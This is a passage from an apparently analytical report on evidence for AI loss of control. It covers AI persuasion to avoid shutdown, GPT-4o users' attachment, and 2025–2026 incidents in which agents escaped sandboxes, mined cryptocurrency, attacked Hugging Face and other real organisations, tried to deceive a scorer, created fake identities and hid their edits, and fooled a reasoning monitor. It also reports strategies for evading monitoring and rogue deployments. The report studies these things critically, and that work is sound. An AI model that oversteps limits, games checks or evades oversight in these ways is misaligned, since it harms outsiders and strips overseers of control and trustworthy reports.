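The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, and mostly got signatures from people who did. This suggests that a system could most easily influence the actions of people who already want to keep it. A manager whose bonus depends on a profitable system may need only a little encouragement to postpone a shutdown. A security officer who considers the system dangerous would first have to change her mind, and then act against what she had thought was her duty.

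Persuading someone to wait is also easier than persuading them to do something forbidden. The gatekeeper in an AI-box game has to release the AI deliberately, but an operator can leave a system running by doing nothing. This is probably the best argument for taking the hypothesis seriously, because organisations often postpone unpleasant decisions even when no AI is persuading them to.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI does not seem to protect people much. The study of expert debaters cites evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Specific warnings help more, as Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues found in *LLM Wardens* (2026) when a second AI alerted users to apparent manipulation during a conversation.

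An organisation can also decide how many people a system would have to persuade. Suppose the system has an independent 30% chance of persuading each of five operators. If any one of them can switch it off, it has to persuade all five, and its chance of success is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five have to agree to switch it off, it has to persuade only one, and its chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The operators would not be independent in practice, since they talk to one another and the same argument might convince several of them. Still, a company that requires everyone's agreement before it interrupts a valuable system makes it much easier for the system to avoid shutdown through persuasion.

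Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control and rated the evidence for persuasion "weakly plausible". Their review covers models up to mid-2025, so it excludes the contests with expert debaters. Those contests strengthen the evidence that models can persuade people, but they add little evidence on whether a model could persuade an operator to ignore a duty.

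### Is persuasion a narrow skill?

Good human persuaders use many abilities at once. A saleswoman works out what a customer wants, remembers what the product can do, notices when he is getting bored, and decides what to leave out. If an AI system also needs all these abilities to persuade people, one that is superhuman at persuasion can hardly be ordinary at everything else.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a persuader has to work out what the listener thinks. It uses a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. A listener who learns everything will choose a different proposal. In the harder version, the persuader has to find out what the listener already knows and cares about before deciding what to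 reveal.

In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts and never volunteered information. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 6% of the harder games, no better than chance, while human persuaders succeeded in 29%. In later experiments, real people took the listener's place:

| Listener in the harder version | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|
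| A program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% |
| People with preferences that the researchers assigned | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% |

The differences between o3 and the human persuaders in the last two rows could be due to chance, but o3 was clearly far more successful with people than with the program. It asked few questions and gave many facts, but the human listeners often made up for this by mentioning what they cared about.

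Persuading ordinary people therefore does not seem to require a carefully planned model of the listener. This makes persuasion a narrower skill than it looks, though still broader than chess. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, on ten political issues. A system needs wide knowledge and fluent language to do that, even if some of the claims are false. Such a persuader is a broad system with uneven abilities or, if it is a small model, a broad but weak one.

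Persuading operators to cancel a shutdown may be more like the game against the program. The system has to recognise that it could be shut down, find out who will decide, and work out which evidence they will consider. An operator with a fixed rule, such as switching the system off if it ever contacts an outside server, resembles the program in the experiment, because a flood of loosely relevant facts should not sway her. But she would have to check the server records herself, since the system could lie about them.

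OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so these results are also old by the standards of the field, and newer models may be much better at planning a conversation. The experiment shows that a model can persuade people without this ability, but it doesn't show whether newer models still lack it.

Operators could also apply the finding about speed by limiting the system to short, slow messages. This might remove most of its advantage over people, though it could still argue about as well as a coached champion debater.

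### GPT-4o and the people who defended it

People may want to keep a system even without any prompting from it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and some users came to think of it as a friend or partner. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as a bereavement. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

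There is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of this. AI companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward warmth and flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. A chatbot can learn to win people's affection without any aim beyond the next reply, much as a recommendation algorithm can learn to hold their attention.

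The episode is good evidence that users' attachment to an AI system can make it hard to withdraw. OpenAI reversed its decision almost immediately after customers responded with anger and, in some cases, distress. This required no planning or awareness of a possible shutdown on the system's part, so a much more limited companion chatbot could probably have a similar effect on its users.

The GPT-4o case is poor evidence that users' attachment could make a system impossible to stop. OpenAI was able to withdraw the model both times. It brought the model back after the first withdrawal by choice, to please its customers, and protests did not prevent the final retirement. GPT-4o was neither unstoppable nor resisting in the senses used here. Nobody had claimed that keeping it online would cause a catastrophe. If there had been strong evidence of danger, OpenAI would have had much more reason to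 ignore the protests, although devoted users might not have believed the evidence.

If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its admirers could have kept their own copies running for as long as they liked. Bengio and colleagues mention the risk that attached users might try to free a closed model. These users would need someone with access to its weights, such as an employee or a hacker, but one such person might be enough.

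## Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their assigned limits

In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents got past their limits during training exercises and security tests without human help. Nobody had planned these events, whereas in most of the shutdown and replication experiments, researchers had set up the conflict or told the model to spread.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

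*Let It Flow* (2025), by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a language-model agent for programming and similar work. ROME practised by running code and using tools in sandboxes, which are meant to isolate a program from other systems. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining.

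The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside hacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, at times when ROME was running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors to mining and opened a channel through which an outside computer could have got around the firewall. None of its tasks called for either. The mining wasted computing power, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. The researchers then created examples of agents doing their tasks safely, for use in later training.

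The paper calls the events "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that money or computing power was a means to some end. That is possible, but the paper does not give ROME's reasoning and reports no attempt by ROME to spend the proceeds or keep running elsewhere. ROME's actions may also have served no purpose, since an agent in reinforcement learning tries many things.

ROME learned partly from records of stronger models at work, so it was probably the weakest system in these incidents. It could still write and run many kinds of programs, which makes it much broader than a specialized system.

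### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents being tested ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, most of them on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each was supposed to work alone and offline, but all could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They exploited flaws in that service to get onto the internet and leave messages for one another.

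Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents divided up the work. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

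The agents did all this to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret answers. But they thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had not found in the intended way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so they could have passed days earlier.

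In late May, during training, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. New agents had a message board running again by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI realised this only after a security alert on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It then began stopping the tests.

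The agents obtained some private data and many login details from Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

When the agents were locked out, one guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance and decided to wait. Although the agents were skilled at breaking in, at least some of them did not recognise that people had started to respond to the attack. The attack had already lost most of its coordinators, whose runs all ended at the same moment on 12 July, apparently for an unrelated reason.

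### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that built the tests.

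| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its target | Did it stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | The company was real, but presumably part of the exercise | No |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Put malicious software in a public library; 15 systems installed it, and one gave Claude a way into a security firm's database | Everything was simulated | No; the library's security system removed the software after about an hour |
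| **An internal research model** | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application | Simulated at first, and later real | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 kept working on a task it should have abandoned and broke into outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

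OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to get out, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open. Each Claude model also worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues found faked command records in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts they examined. Most were small tests of a way to fool the scorer, but the same method could mislead a human investigator.

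The less elaborate attacks went unnoticed for longer. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims in its three incidents, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

### Fake accounts in a British test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. Across 122 runs, seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. The institute gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

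In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone questioned the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

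The institute's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, they ended every run and isolated the machines. They found no resulting harm, but the institute says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than any technical barrier. It paused its riskiest tests, then added tighter network controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

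A mistake in the instructions led some agents to think the task had no legitimate solution. This probably encouraged them to look elsewhere, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because agents did the same in runs with correct instructions.

### Did the models know that their targets were real?

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. By September the company had withdrawn this explanation, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

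To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the software-library attack, after editing the evidence about whether the setting was real. Clearer signs that it was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the attack, were much more likely to conclude that the setting was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also calls the model reckless.

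The British institute reached a similar conclusion about the fake accounts. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the original incident, the agent reasoned that the website was real but treated the developers on it as part of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form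 of dishonesty".

These replays really were simulations, so a model that refused to believe its target was real would have been right. The results therefore cannot fully separate disbelief from indifference to whether the target was real. Still, a model that cared a great deal about this should have checked more carefully and should not have needed such bad arguments. Mythos 5 most likely discounted evidence that would have required it to give up the task, which is neither an honest mistake nor a plan to hurt anyone.

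There is clearer evidence that other models knew their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, although it became much less likely to do so when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. A few refused to take part for that reason, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." This is the strongest evidence in any of the incidents that models knowingly acted against real outsiders, but the investigators had only six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records.

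Biased reasoning can also weaken oversight unintentionally. Anthropic later gave the record of the software-library attack to an AI monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor raised no alarm because Mythos 5's arguments convinced it, too, that everything was simulated.

Newer models have not all improved. In simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

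### Were they seeking power?

Apart from ROME's mining, nearly everything these models did served an assigned test. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in its own incidents. OpenAI's agents came closest to seeking power. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group, and one wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". But the group was still trying to pass the test, and neither investigation reports any plan by the models to keep running afterward.

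The agents' work could still continue after they stopped running, and this did not require any single agent to have a long-term plan. The agent that started OpenAI's main message board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others. In the British test, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Ending one agent's run therefore does not necessarily end what it was doing. Erasing the first message board at OpenAI did not end the activity either, because new copies of the same model, stuck on similar tasks, came up with the same idea again within days.

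Most of these models, though very uneven in their abilities, were among the most capable in the world, so the incidents provide almost no evidence about what a specialist system would do. They are better evidence about broad but weaker models. Finding unknown flaws in OpenAI's service took great skill, but Claude got into its victims' systems mostly through weak passwords and similar lapses, which a much less capable model could exploit if it had the same access. Such a model might also be less likely to notice that it had left the exercise.

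None of these agents proved unstoppable. Anthropic's internal research model ended its attack by itself, and people at OpenAI and the British institute were able to stop their agents without unacceptable losses. This is only moderately reassuring, because an incident becomes known only if somebody notices it. Anthropic found its cases because it had kept its records and had a reason to search them, and the British institute has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for others. A developer that keeps poor records might find nothing. People would almost certainly have noticed an agent that did obvious damage and could not be stopped, so the absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that there has been no such agent. It is much weaker evidence about agents that did little damage and left few traces.

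## What expert assessments and forecasts conclude

Most of the evidence on loss of control comes from individual experiments and incidents. Four groups have tried to judge the risk more broadly. Uuk and colleagues scored published experiments for quality, while Bengio and colleagues summarised the research with guidance from more than 100 experts. Researchers tested unreleased models from inside AI companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked specialists for forecasts.

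### Scoring the published experiments

Uuk and colleagues began with six accounts of how people might lose control of AI, including Carlsmith's and Aguirre's. From these they took eight properties that a dangerous system would supposedly need, and they chose 19 studies that had tested models for them. Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 assessments in all. Three of the researchers independently scored each one on three kinds of validity:

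- Construct validity is whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. A model may recognise a test question only because it has memorised it, for example, and not because it understands its situation.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. Copying files to another machine is only part of autonomous replication.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

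The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a result "speculative", however striking it was. A result with mostly "caution" scores was rated "weakly plausible" if it was evidence for the property and "weakly implausible" if it was evidence against. A result needed at least two "reasonable" scores to be rated "highly" plausible or implausible. The researchers also worked out how stricter or more lenient scoring would change each verdict.

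| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking (earning reward through an unintended shortcut) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
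| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal, like the coin-collecting agent) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

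Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The term describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and they say explicitly that it is not a probability. An event with "weakly plausible" evidence could be very likely or very unlikely.

The labels are less informative than they look because the raters chose "caution" 79% of the time, which made most properties almost certain to get a "weak" verdict. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest, but raters would often agree by chance when most scores are the same. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.24, although a measure designed for such lopsided scores gave 0.67.

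The researchers labelled replication "speculative" because the two studies of it conflicted, though both scored fairly well. The experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which some models completed a whole copy of themselves, supported the claim that models can replicate, and the British benchmark of separate tasks counted against it. Goal misgeneralisation earned a better label from a single study that nobody had contradicted. The researchers stopped searching in August 2025, before the experiments in which models broke into other machines and installed copies of themselves. Under their rules, one more supporting study of similar quality would probably raise replication to "weakly plausible".

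The verdict on situational awareness matters because Carlsmith's argument depends on something very similar, but it offers only limited reassurance. The highest-scoring study in the review found that models failed tests of situational awareness, and the studies that found the opposite could not rule out memorisation. However, this is the only verdict that reverses under more lenient scoring. The definition is also demanding, since it requires a model to know what it is, draw sensible conclusions about its circumstances, and act on them. A model needs much less than that to block a shutdown it has just read about, and the gridworld agent that learned to press the button had no situational awareness.

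The review covers only general-purpose AI that seeks power, so it provides little evidence about narrow systems. It leaves out passive loss of control and systems that are merely unpredictable. This excludes worms, runaway trading programs and dependence on software, which are the best-documented cases involving systems without general intelligence.

The models Uuk and colleagues reviewed are also old, dating from mid-2025 or earlier. None of the studies got the top score for external validity, and they doubt that responsible research on the most dangerous properties could ever get it. It would be irresponsible, for example, to release a model just to see whether it escapes. The attacks on real organisations in 2026 accidentally provided some of the missing evidence.

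### The International AI Safety Report's verdict

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control: acting autonomously on long plans, deceiving people, inferring what people believe and want, being situationally aware, evading oversight, persuading people, and replicating and adapting. They found early signs of these in the systems of early 2026, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". To cause loss of control, a system would also need a tendency to use its capabilities against people and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

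The international advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the text. The verdict is therefore the judgement of researchers who had read the literature, not the result of a vote or a calculation.

The experts had several reasons for this assessment. AI agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. When models misbehaved in experiments, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

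These reasons apply to some routes more than others. Identity checks hinder an agent that rents its computers but not a worm that runs on stolen ones. The evidence on long tasks is also dated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By May, according to Wiblin, METR had found that the best models could complete almost all of its software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the change is large.

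Bengio and colleagues also disagree with Uuk and colleagues about situational awareness, writing that leading models are starting to show instances of it reliably. Much of this disagreement is about standards. Bengio and colleagues define each capability by what a system visibly does, so a model that says it is being tested and behaves differently as a result counts as having some situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues want evidence that the model is not just repeating a familiar pattern. Bengio and colleagues' standard is more useful to an operator whose system behaves well only during tests.

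### Could a model run an operation of its own?

METR studied a more specific danger that it calls a "rogue deployment," in which a group of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. A METR tester, David Rein, also spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses.

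METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Wiblin leaves out "plausibly" when he reports this, which makes the finding sound more certain than it is.

METR had a fairly mundane motive in mind, which was completing assigned tasks. Models try very hard to do this, and they cheat when the tasks are difficult. On one hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Wiblin thinks a model would most likely start a rogue deployment to get more computing power for its assigned work. This fits the shutdown experiments, in which an ordinary task was often a sufficient motive.

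Keeping a deployment going is much harder than starting one, because the agents have to understand what is monitoring them, avoid leaving suspicious traces and survive an investigation without making a serious mistake. Rein wrote descriptions of 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He expected the company to catch a hostile model within days, or at most weeks, because doing anything significant takes many separate actions.

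Wiblin explains that the models were strongest at tasks where they could try something, see at once whether it had worked, and try again. They were weak at tasks that required judgement. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as possible, and in four runs it made nothing.

The system was very skilled at most steps and had very little skill at one or two. This is good evidence that a system with such uneven skills could act without permission for a while, and that surviving a determined search takes a kind of judgement this one lacked. OpenAI's agents showed the same weakness in July 2026, when at least one of them mistook the human response to their attack for a maintenance problem.

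METR is unusually frank about the limits of its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, companies could remove confidential details, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not consider very relevant. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding should not reassure anyone about December's models.

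### A low estimate that depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's models. On misalignment, it first argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It later argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that, if it existed, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

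Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

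An estimate that depends on models being weak is valid only until they improve, and evaluators are finding it harder to tell how weak they are. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the model still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

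A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looked at a different danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. The reviewers had much better access to confidential information. They again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, models may not remain weak for long, and the low estimate of misalignment risk depends on that weakness.

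The models in these reviews are among the most general ever built, so the reviews suggest that broad ability is not enough for lasting loss of control, though they cannot show whether it is necessary.

### Forecasting worms that people release

GovAI's study is the only one of the four with a numerical forecast, and that forecast is about misuse. John Halstead and Luca Righetti considered how much damage people might do if AI helped them write worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which need not contain any AI themselves.

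The researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) in waves between July 2025 and January 2026. Each wave had 17 to 21 respondents, who first read an early version of the study. The survey compared a scenario in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an "elite exploit", which can spread through widely used software without any action by its users. Unless told otherwise, respondents assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

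In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damages for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Expected damages weight each possible outcome by its probability, so a 10% chance of a $100 billion attack counts as $10 billion. GovAI's own model combines how many attackers are willing, how many are able and how much harm they could do. It gave a smaller increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but counted only the first major attack.

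The experts, the superforecasters and the authors broadly agreed on the size of the risk. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the respondents had read the authors' analysis before answering. They disagreed considerably about how willing governments would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

The median respondent in each group thought the risk would be lower if the developer either kept the model on its own computers, with safeguards, or gave trusted defenders a four-month head start before an open release. But estimates of the benefit varied widely. Some respondents thought skilled attackers would get around the safeguards, and some doubted four months would be long enough.

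The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because the forecasts came before Anthropic's Mythos models, which are much better at developing exploits.

None of these figures estimates loss of control, since a very costly worm may soon stop spreading. But the study partly supports the case that narrow systems can be dangerous. It concluded, and its respondents agreed, that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the rest of the work of making such a worm, often at least ten times harder. An AI system with only that skill could therefore supply most of what an attacker lacks, as the drug-discovery program did for toxic molecules.

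### Did anyone test whether general intelligence is necessary?

The three assessments of loss of control identify much the same gap. Bengio and colleagues point to sustained autonomous operation, METR points to making a deployment robust, and Uuk and colleagues note that no study has shown a system that kept replicating through a realistic series of obstacles. They relied on different evidence, so their agreement deserves some weight. None estimates the probability of loss of control.

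None of these assessments tested whether a system needs general intelligence to cause loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as involving general-purpose AI, which excludes specialist systems. Uuk and colleagues took their list of necessary properties from earlier theoretical work and did not check whether loss of control could occur without some of them. They treat generality as one aspect of agency and do not score it separately. METR examined the companies' most capable models because those were the ones it was worried about.

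These choices are reasonable for finding out whether today's leading systems are dangerous, but they mean that the assessments are not evidence that narrower systems are safe. A direct test would take several systems that are equally good at breaking into computers but differ in how much else they can do, give them the same access, and have people try to remove them. The Toronto worm is the closest example of such a system, but nobody tried to remove it.
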